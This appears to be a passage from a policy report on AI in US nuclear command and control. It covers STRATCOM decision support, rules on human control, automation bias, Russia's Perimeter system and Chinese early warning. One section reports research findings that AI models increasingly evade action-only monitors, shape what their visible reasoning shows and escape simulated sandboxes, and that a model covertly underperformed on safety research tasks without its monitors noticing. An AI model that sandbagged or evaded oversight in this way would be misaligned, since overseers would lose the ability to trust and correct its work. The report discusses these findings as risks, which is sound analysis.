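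The Air Force is also considering wireless links in the wider missile fields. In a 2025 request to industry, *Missile Field Cellular Communications*, it asked about 5G networks for security and maintenance crews at Sentinel sites. With such a network, a technician at a remote silo could query an AI tool on the spot. The Air Force could add or remove that tool without changing the launch system, as long as it kept the 5G network separate from the launch network.

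Weight, power and cooling limit the computers an aircraft can carry. A data-centre server with eight AI processors draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts and weighs about 130 kilograms without shielding. A 747 could carry one fairly easily. The E-130J's contractors are already struggling with weight, so any new computer would compete for weight with equipment the mission needs. The E-130J also has less use for AI, since its crew mainly relays messages. The E-4C is a better candidate for decision support, because its passengers would be receiving conflicting reports and choosing between options.

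Even on the E-4C, the lack of hardened processors would be an obstacle to running AI models on board. Crews could instead use models on the ground through a satellite link, but they would lose access if an attack cut the link. The Air Force would then need to train crews to work both with and without AI, because those who relied on it would lose it when they were under the most pressure.

### Open designs and who controls them

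Engineers can make a system easier to change later by dividing it into parts that connect in standard ways, so that another company can replace one part without redesigning the rest. The Pentagon calls this a modular open systems approach, and in November 2025 the secretary of defence told programmes to use it as much as possible. Officials told GAO that Sentinel would have the "modular capacity" to adapt as technology changes. GAO's 2026 assessment found that the E-130J programme had documented such an approach but not yet begun to apply it, which suggests that the Navy may settle the aircraft's design first and try to make it modular afterwards.

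Ownership claims can restrict the use of a design that is nominally open. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center has published a notice about drawings for the Airborne Launch Control System on the E-6B. Rolm, a maker of rugged military computers, had marked the drawings to restrict their use. The government believes that whoever held the rights has abandoned them, and it intends to challenge the markings. Decades after buying the equipment, the Air Force is still working out whether it may freely share the drawings with companies that could make replacement parts.

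If a contractor owns the interfaces to Sentinel's monitoring software, the Air Force might be able to add an AI model only from that contractor, or only at a price the contractor sets. It would also find it harder to have outside experts test the model. Buying the rights to the interfaces at the start costs more, but the Space Force's FORGE system shows that government ownership is possible.

Certification affects how open a system is to change in practice. GAO reported in 2026 that nuclear certification of the software for the Long Range Standoff weapon, the Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, remained a risk although contractors had delivered 12 of 14 planned releases. If the certifiers required more changes, the missile could be late. A programme that has been through certification will be reluctant to reopen its software for an optional improvement.

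Designers can reduce the burden by drawing a firm boundary around the functions that need certification, such as receiving an order, checking its codes and launching a missile. Software outside that boundary, such as programs for scheduling maintenance or summarising reports, could then change often. If one program does both kinds of work, a small improvement to its summaries could require a review of the whole program. Combining them would keep AI out for longer but would also delay security fixes, so it is a poor way to control AI. A written rule against learned models in the certified part would exclude them more reliably without slowing repairs to other software.

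Open designs make slow upgrades a weaker limit on AI. Adding a modern model to the Minuteman III launch centres would mean replacing much of the hardware. With a modular Sentinel, the Air Force would replace the hardware once, and later additions could be software projects lasting months or a few years. The long wait for new hardware would then no longer protect against a bad decision.

Looking Glass-Next has the most choices left because the Air Force has not settled its requirements. If Minuteman III stays in service until 2050 and the new aircraft arrives in the late 2030s, its crew will have to be able to launch both Minuteman and Sentinel missiles. The Air Force could carry over the old launch control equipment, with its disputed drawings, or build a new version that works with both missiles. Either way, part of the aircraft would have to follow the signals and codes of Minuteman III,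 which was first deployed in 1970.

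## US Strategic Command's plans for AI and the rules on it

STRATCOM has its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where its staff revise strike plans, defend the command network against intruders and prepare advice for the president. They do this work on office computers, so they could be using AI many years before it is installed in a bomber or a launch centre.

### What is in use, in testing and only planned

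STRATCOM's commanders have mostly spoken publicly about what they want from AI, and much less often about what their staff already use. General Anthony Cotton (2024), in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders in complex situations with little time. He wanted software to replace manual data entry and to sort and display the data. University research centres were helping to organise the command's data, but he thought that work had a long way to go.

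Five months later, Cotton told senators that AI would also help defend NC3 against cyberattacks (*Testimony of General Anthony J. Cotton*). Congress had ordered a pilot project, led by STRATCOM, to develop a standard way to monitor NC3 networks on any make of hardware. Cotton did not say that the pilot already used AI.

In September 2025 Major General Brandon Parker, STRATCOM's director of global operations, said that modernised NC3 would include machine learning and AI to aid operators (Vergun, 2025, *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization*). Before he succeeded Cotton, Admiral Richard Correll told senators in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that staff were writing "AI-ready" software to combine information about radio frequencies. "AI-ready" means only that AI could be added later.

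GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports an August 2026 speech in which Correll said AI could supply decision support tools, model missions quickly and detect signs of change long before a human analyst would. He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies don't share their data.

| Task | Latest public statement | Stage |
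|---|---|---|
| Planning the use of radio frequencies | Planning software launched, "AI-ready" tool in development (October 2025) | In use, but no confirmed AI |
| Monitoring NC3 networks for intruders | Pilot project, with AI planned (March 2025) | Test |
| Decision support for leaders | Tools in development (October 2024) | Development |
| Modelling missions and wargames | AI could do this (August 2026) | Intention |

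STRATCOM commanders' public statements about decision support hardly changed in 22 months. The command may have finished some tools in secret, and neither commander had a reason to list them. Its staff may also be using general-purpose models. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives its workforce access to AI models, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media. The commanders did not say whether anyone at STRATCOM uses it for work connected to nuclear planning.

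### Why headquarters software can change in months

The Air Force has to harden and certify a new bomber radio, then wait about four years for the whole fleet to pass through the depot. A headquarters server does not have to go through these steps. Engineers can install a program on every planner's computer overnight and remove it the next day if it fails. Nuclear certification may not apply to a program that only helps staff write a briefing.

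The services buy most NC3 equipment, and Correll told senators that he opposed letting STRATCOM's NC3 office buy any. But STRATCOM can develop software for its own planners, as it is doing for radio frequencies.

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept the security risk in writing by granting what the Pentagon calls an authority to operate. Cotton complained in 2024 that these approvals took too long and that incompatible data formats held the command back. Secrecy adds work because a model on an unclassified network can't access war plans, and a copy on each secret network needs its own approval and skilled staff. Cotton told senators that he needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification.

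The administration is pressing officials to adopt AI faster. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying processes so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Even if an approval takes a year, STRATCOM could replace its models several times in the time the Air Force takes to fit one radio to its bombers.

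Software for the aircraft and launch centres cannot change this quickly. Chris Adams, who manages Northrop Grumman's strategic space business, compared replacing NC3 to grabbing the next ring in a playground before letting go of the last one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Planners trying out a new tool can easily keep the previous method available, since it is still on the same computer.

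### From a summary to a launch order

Suppose the United States is at war with a nuclear-armed country, and STRATCOM's staff are receiving hundreds of reports an hour. A model sorts them by importance. It gives the top rank to a report that the enemy's mobile missiles are leaving their bases. Another report, that the same units do this every autumn for an exercise, comes ninetieth, and nobody reads it before the next briefing.

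An analyst then asks the model for a one-page summary. An attack is possible according to the sources, but likely according to the summary. The analyst has ten minutes to check the page and misses the change.

Planners next ask for a ranked list of responses, which has to weigh military effect against the danger of escalation. Suppose waiting scores 2 out of 10 for military effect and 9 for avoiding escalation, a conventional strike scores 6 for both, and a limited nuclear strike scores 9 and 2. If military effect counts for 40 per cent of the total, waiting comes first with 6.2 points, followed by the conventional strike with 6.0 and the nuclear strike with 4.8. If it counts for 60 per cent, the nuclear strike comes first with 6.2 and waiting comes last with 4.8.

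Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model usually has no explicit weights that a planner can inspect, and how it ranks options may depend on how the planner words the request. Asking how to "restore deterrence" might produce a different list from asking how to end the war.

STRATCOM's commander presents the top options to the president in the conference, and the president has a few minutes to pick one. A command centre then encodes the order, and the crews check the codes and launch. Although every radio, lock and procedure works as designed and a person acts at every step, AI has influenced what the president believed was happening and which responses seemed reasonable.

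Staff officers have always filtered reports and ranked options, and they make the same kinds of mistakes as AI models. A tired officer might also have missed the report about the autumn exercise, and a good model might have found it. But if every desk uses the same model, its omissions will recur in every briefing, and an adviser who disagrees will have no separate account to cite. Cotton seems to have had a related worry, since he asked in his 2024 speech for research on the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

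### The human-in-the-loop commitment

The strongest US policy statement on this subject, a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it covers informing the president, the commitment applies to warnings and advice as well as the launch itself.

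Its status under the current administration is less clear. Cotton repeated the sentence almost word for word in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. By August 2026 the administration had not published a successor to the review. GovCIO Media reported that Correll made a narrower promise in a speech that month, saying AI would not replace humans for key decisions.

Other officers have been less strict about human control. At a 2025 symposium, Air Force and Space Force officers discussed using AI to help orders reach the forces faster and more securely. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that they said people would always be "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to act before anything happens, while a person on the loop watches a machine act and can step in, though there might be no time to do so during a missile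 attack.

The administration has also withdrawn one written safeguard. In October 2024 President Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* describes a companion framework that prohibited, among other things, removing the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded and replaced NSM-25, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the advocacy group EPIC objected that the new memorandum had no equivalent framework.

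After the change, an agency that wanted to automate part of the advice would face fewer written rules. This doesn't mean that officials want a machine to make nuclear decisions, and the United States agreed with China in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What Congress has required

Congress stated its own position in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text. Congress welcomed the "considered use" of AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning. It also made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether by affecting how weapons function, how crews validate orders, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

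Section 1638 is a law, but its policy statement is narrower than the 2022 sentence. It covers the execution of the president's decision but not the advice that informs it, so the summary and ranked list in the example above would comply. The section sets no test, names no official to enforce it and creates no penalty.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. Basumallik and colleagues describe one that requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. SACCS had 175 users in 2016, and a tool for nuclear planners could easily have fewer. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the definition leaves out systems still in research or testing, and warn that some of the most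 powerful systems could have very few users.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter draft for fiscal year 2027. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also create a repository of AI failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

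| Rule | AI launching a weapon | AI advice to the president | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions | Policy, with no successor by August 2026 |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Human action required | Not covered | Law, without enforcement |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Prohibited | Not covered by the nuclear ban | Committee approval, June 2026 |
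| Gillibrand bill | Prohibited | Nuclear targeting prohibited | Introduced June 2026 |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would also prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons and leave that decision to the president alone, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes a wider ban that includes using AI to target nuclear weapons. The committee left targeting out of its draft.

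STRATCOM has announced no plan to let AI launch anything, so the Senate draft's nuclear ban would not change any project it has described and would still allow its decision support. The 2022 sentence mentions informing the president, but an analyst who spends thirty seconds reading a summary before forwarding it would probably still count as a human in the loop. None of these nuclear rules sets a minimum time for checking, requires staff to see the reports a model left out, or requires anyone to tell the president that AI helped write the advice.

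The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover a tool that ranks options, because such a tool is not a weapon. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, forecasts an update to the directive that could radically alter the US approach to AI in war.

### How people use a machine's advice

People often accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to most problems but missed a few. When it missed a problem, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same problems without a computer.

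Training in a task helps people resist wrong advice from AI, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the advice was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82 and 45 per cent.

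Suppose radiologists in both groups would be right 75 per cent of the time without advice. On these figures, the most experienced would do better with the tool only if it was right more than about 81 per cent of the time, and the least experienced only if it was right more than about 92 per cent. In a nuclear crisis, nobody would know a tool's accuracy.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to officers. But it suggests that a short course on AI could make staff too trusting,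 and that STRATCOM needs more thorough training.

Advocates of decision support can point to stronger evidence from the same field of medicine. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI chose which scans needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other, and did 44 per cent less reading with AI. Experts can therefore do better overall with a good tool even if they sometimes defer to bad advice.

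Correll similarly argues that an AI model that detects a change early gives leaders more time, and that a president with more time is less likely to act on a false warning. This benefit could be large. In June 1980, SAC's duty controller moved bomber crews within two minutes of a false display because waiting was too risky.

It is hard to find out whether an AI tool for nuclear command works well. Radiologists see thousands of scans a year and eventually learn who had cancer, but STRATCOM can only simulate a nuclear crisis, using recordings, exercises and wargames. In 2024 it held two major exercises, and its components held another 25. If staff made a serious error of judgement in 20 per cent of exercises and a tool cut this to 10 per cent, a standard test would need about 200 exercises with the tool and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. At 27 exercises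 a year, that would take almost 15 years.

Small tabletop sessions would give results much sooner, especially if each one included many separate judgements. Testers could plant errors in the model's advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many the staff caught. STRATCOM could also have analysts write down their own views before seeing the model's, though that would take time, which the tool was supposed to save.

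### Checking what a model is doing

A planner who gets a ranked list of options will want to know why the top one came first. Many of the most capable models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people check that text for mistakes and misbehaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that this text is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed computing environments), and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

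The result about visible reasoning matters more for STRATCOM than the sandbox tests, which involved explicit instructions to escape and so don't show that a planning tool would try to deceive officers. A model could give a clear, sensible explanation for its ranking that has little to do with how it produced the ranking, and an officer might trust the ranking more because of the explanation.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a problem closer to staff work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks that the prompt presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent on matching tasks presented as research on AI capabilities. The model gave users no sign that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the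 work. Nuclear planning might well raise such doubts, so planners could receive a weak set of options from a model that appeared to be cooperating fully.

STRATCOM doesn't have to use the most capable models. A simple program that searches reports for place names, or a small model that sorts them by subject, is much easier to test than a model that writes summaries, because its output has few possible forms. Someone can check 10,000 sorted reports and count the errors, but a summary can be wrong in many ways. However, summarization tools would save senior staff the most effort.

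### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon depends on companies for the most capable AI models, and one company tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion.

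The courts have disagreed about the label. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

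The dispute was not about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's two disputed limits would not obviously have stopped STRATCOM from using Claude to summarise reports. The dispute also does little to limit the supply of AI models, because OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the Pentagon can download open-weight models and run them on its own computers without a vendor's continued consent. Losing one supplier could delay a project built around that supplier's model, but it wouldn't keep AI out of the headquarters.

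The dispute's effect on later contracts may last longer. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This means a company could not withdraw a model on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Crowell & Moring's note says the memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. A company that wanted to restrict nuclear uses would therefore risk losing its other government work.

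The approval rule helps a nuclear user because testers can study the same version of a model that officers use. If the vendor could change the model at any time, last month's tests would not apply to this month's version. But a vendor that finds a serious flaw has to wait for permission to fix it, and officers may keep using the flawed version in the meantime.

### What holds AI back at headquarters

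Hardware is the main barrier to AI in the aircraft and launch centres, but it does little to keep AI out of STRATCOM's offices. Policy isn't much of a barrier there either, since the 2022 review called for advanced decision support and Section 1638 supports the use of AI in planning. Commanders complain instead about poor data, slow security approvals and too few skilled staff. A determined administration could reduce these problems within a year or two.

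Commanders' trust in AI is harder to assess. They have said that they don't want AI to make nuclear decisions, but they have not said publicly what evidence would persuade them to rely on its summaries. They could start relying on a tool almost immediately if a few successful uses impress them, or wait until about 2041 if they want exercises to prove that it helps. Trust could be either the strongest limit or the weakest, and it could change when a new commander takes over.

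A paper from the Federation of American Scientists finds that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. This is good news, since it means no approved programme is under way to automate them. However, AI tools at headquarters can spread without an explicit decision, and so without the written requirement, budget and tests that usually come with one and that outsiders such as Congress could examine. An office might first use a model to translate reports, then to shorten them, and later to draft the commander's briefing, with each step seeming too small to need higher approval.

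STRATCOM could prevent this by listing the documents used to brief a presidential conference and requiring its commander's signature before staff use AI to prepare any of them. It could write such a rule in weeks, without waiting for new hardware.

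## Russia, China and automated command

STRATCOM's staff could start using AI to prepare their advice to the president within months, long before the Air Force finishes its new aircraft and launch centres. A country can also automate its nuclear command without AI. In the 1980s Soviet engineers automated most of the steps between a nuclear attack and the order to retaliate, using computers far weaker than a modern phone.

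### How Perimeter works

The Soviet military built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, in case an attack killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of the system in the United States. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and US officials had confirmed key details.

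According to Blair, in a crisis the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, must first send part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station near Moscow. The station can then order a launch without further instructions. Its equipment checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. If both have happened, it sends a launch order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets take off and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes to missiles across the country, which launch without any action by their crews.

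The Soviet Union tested part of this on 13 November 1984. The station sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The exercise showed that an order could launch a missile without its crew, but not that the sensors could recognise a nuclear attack.

The Soviet system followed a simple decision rule, which the journalist Nicholas Thompson described as four if/then conditions, according to the blog Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Checking a few sensors and communication lines takes very little computing power, so the 1976 computers in SACCS, the US Air Force's message network, could have run a similar program. Old hardware therefore never prevented the United States from building something like it. The Soviet Union needed its leaders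 to approve such a system.

### Which step people keep

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records two people who worked on Perimeter giving incompatible accounts of how automated it was. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said the system was in place and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines that the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

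*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) relies mainly on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter. In this account, the system passes launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

| Account | What the sensors detect | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Light, radioactivity, air pressure | Switch the system on in a crisis |
| Blair's interviews, 1993 | Nuclear explosions, lost communications | Switch it on, then carry out some mechanical procedures |
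| Surikov, 1993 | Ground shaking, light, radiation | Not described, since the automatic trigger was never built |
| Thompson, 2009 | Ground shaking, radiation, air pressure, lost communications | Switch it on, then an officer in the bunker can launch |

The Soviet military most likely built the sensors and command rockets but left the last step to people in the bunker. This fits Surikov's account of a rejected trigger and Blair's description of a small team. Korobushin may have been describing the rejected design. But only Surikov says the chief of the general staff rejected it, and only Korobushin says nobody had to do anything after switching the system on. The evidence that the officer had the authority to decide comes largely from Yarynich.

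Even if an officer decides whether to launch, that person may be a weak safeguard. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, as saying that the duty officers could launch if leaders had given permission in advance, instruments showed nuclear strikes and all communications were lost. An officer in that position would have almost no independent way to check the instruments.

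Less is known about Perimeter's present state. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Thompson said in 2009 that it was on a lower level of alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Ryabikhin also repeats a claim that its central software uses AI, but he calls the claim unconfirmed and says the system's capabilities are unknown. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that a government will automate nuclear retaliation, but not that one has used AI to do it.

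Perimeter arguably made war less likely. Korobushin said Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Leaders who expected the attack to destroy their command system would have had to decide whether to retaliate within those 14 minutes. With Perimeter switched on, they could have waited to see whether any warheads landed. But the system could not deter the United States while it was secret, and a conflict that cut communications could have brought Perimeter closer to launching by mistake.

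### Russia's warning system

The Soviet Union also automated much of its missile warning. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of its warning satellites planned a visual channel to let an operator help judge what the sensors showed, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. The system raises the threat level automatically, though the operator can report separately that a warning looks wrong.

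This kind of human check mattered in September 1983, when the satellite system reported five US missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and waited for confirmation, which never came.

Russia has taken about as long to replace the equipment as the United States takes to do similar work. At the end of 2014 it had three old warning satellites. According to the newspaper Kommersant, which Ryabikhin cites, one had malfunctioned and the other two worked for only a few hours a day. Russia launched the first of a new generation in November 2015. *Early warning*, a page on a website that tracks Russian nuclear forces, estimates that four may have been working in January 2026 and that reliable detection would probably require ten.

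The radars show the same pattern. According to CSIS's *Russia Adds 3 New Radars to Missile Early Warning System* (2017), Russia began replacing them in 2005 and had seven new ones by December 2017. The 2026 list has 11 new radars in operation, but three Soviet-era Dnepr and Daryal radars are still working on Russian territory.

The Soviet Union had already automated much of its nuclear command system, so slow upgrades didn't prevent automation in Russia, but they may have made a mistake more likely. On Korobushin's figures, losing the early-warning satellites would cut the warning of an attack by land-based missiles from about 30 minutes to 14. Ryabikhin puts the satellites' advantage at about a minute, but that seems too low for missiles fired from the United States, which radar detects late in their flight.

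### China's newer equipment

China may have less old warning equipment to replace. In 2019 Ryabikhin counted only the United States and Russia as having full-scale missile-warning systems. In October of that year, President Putin said Russia was helping China build one. If Russian engineers passed on their preference for automation, China's system could be highly automated even without AI.

The best public survey of the subject is by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It draws partly on US government reports and describes a growing network of satellites and several kinds of radar, including over-the-horizon radar and radar meant to detect stealth aircraft. Analysts think joint theatre command posts combine the data.

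The United States suspects that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's rocket force, claimed that China could already do this and react "within a few minutes". He was not speaking for the government, and China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

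There is little evidence that China uses AI for any of this. Su and colleagues write that AI has "not yet been directly associated" with efforts to support launch on warning, though several nuclear-armed states have explored using it in early warning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) considered it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI. At a 2025 workshop, FAS (2025) found a broad understanding that AI was already in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly early warning and signals processing, but the published finding does not name a country or a system.

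Chinese scholars have published more about the dangers of AI in nuclear command than about any programme to use it there. Lu Chuanying, who formerly headed a research centre on cyberspace in Shanghai, warned that AI's lack of transparency could lead people to doubt a nuclear control system's decisions in an emergency. Such articles show that Chinese experts understand the problem, but not what the military is building.

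China hasn't published what software its command posts run, how old their computers are, or whether new software goes through anything like US nuclear certification. The idea that China can build in modern computing from the start is an inference from its new sensors. Its launch equipment could be much older, and its approval process could be slower than the American one.

A new network also has disadvantages. The United States has operated warning satellites since 1970, while China has had much less time to record the glints, fires and rocket launches that a learned filter needs for training. Chinese officers have also had less practice at dismissing false warnings. A false alarm could hardly have caused a launch when China had no means of launching on warning. New sensors and faster missiles create that danger whether or not the software uses AI.

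### Promises of human control

In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised in a joint paper to keep human control over advice on using nuclear weapons as well as launch orders, essentially the same promise as in that year's US Nuclear Posture Review. The paper was for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024, which said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. But the statement doesn't cover software that detects an attack or ranks possible responses, and it gives neither government a way to check what the other does.

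A promise of human control might still allow a system like the Soviet Perimeter. Soviet leaders would have switched it on themselves, and in most accounts people in the bunker still had a role. A government could call that human control even if sensors and fixed rules supplied nearly all the information. According to Su and colleagues, the term "command, control and communications" is also much narrower in China than in the US, referring mainly to software for technical systems.

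Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed human control of nuclear decisions as part of a 2024 document from an international summit on military AI. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Studies by Western institutes suggest that Russian experts want people to keep making these decisions, but the experts' views aren't a government commitment.

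*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) called progress since Lima "modest" and cited the US-China statement as a first step. It added that the Pentagon was giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, had expected talks with China and Russia to be difficult because relations were strained and the two were coordinating more closely. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warned that a more dangerous era lay ahead without new restraints, as the United States, China and Russia all sought to modernise their arsenals.

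### Would automation make threats more believable?

A leader's threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A machine that launches automatically might make the threat credible by removing the leader's ability to back down, much like a driver in a game of chicken throwing away the steering wheel. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

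Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In one variant Putin decided whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each person in the public samples read one variant, while the members of Parliament read both in random order.

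| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated compared with human-controlled | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, milder wording, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
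| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | 0.6 points higher, not significant | About 9 points lower | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The members of Parliament are closer to real decisions, so their results matter most, but those results are mixed. The members thought Russia about equally likely to use nuclear weapons whether or not the threat was automated, yet support for defying the automated threat was nine points lower, equivalent to only 10 or 11 people in a sample of 117. The researchers compared the two threats on three outcomes. If automation had no effect on any of them, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made the members less certain, or made it easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down.

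Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. In the first public sample, 35 per cent of respondents given the vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 per cent of those given an explicit threat.

The experiment also made the automated threat unusually easy to believe. Participants read that British and US intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real enemy would have to convince others of this without revealing how to disable the system. The scenario also concerned a launch in response to conventional attacks. Perimeter was meant to respond to nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, where retaliation was already believable. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether Russia or China would benefit from a system like Perimeter, but they do suggest that a government trying to seize territory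 could see some advantage in one.

### When a rival moves faster

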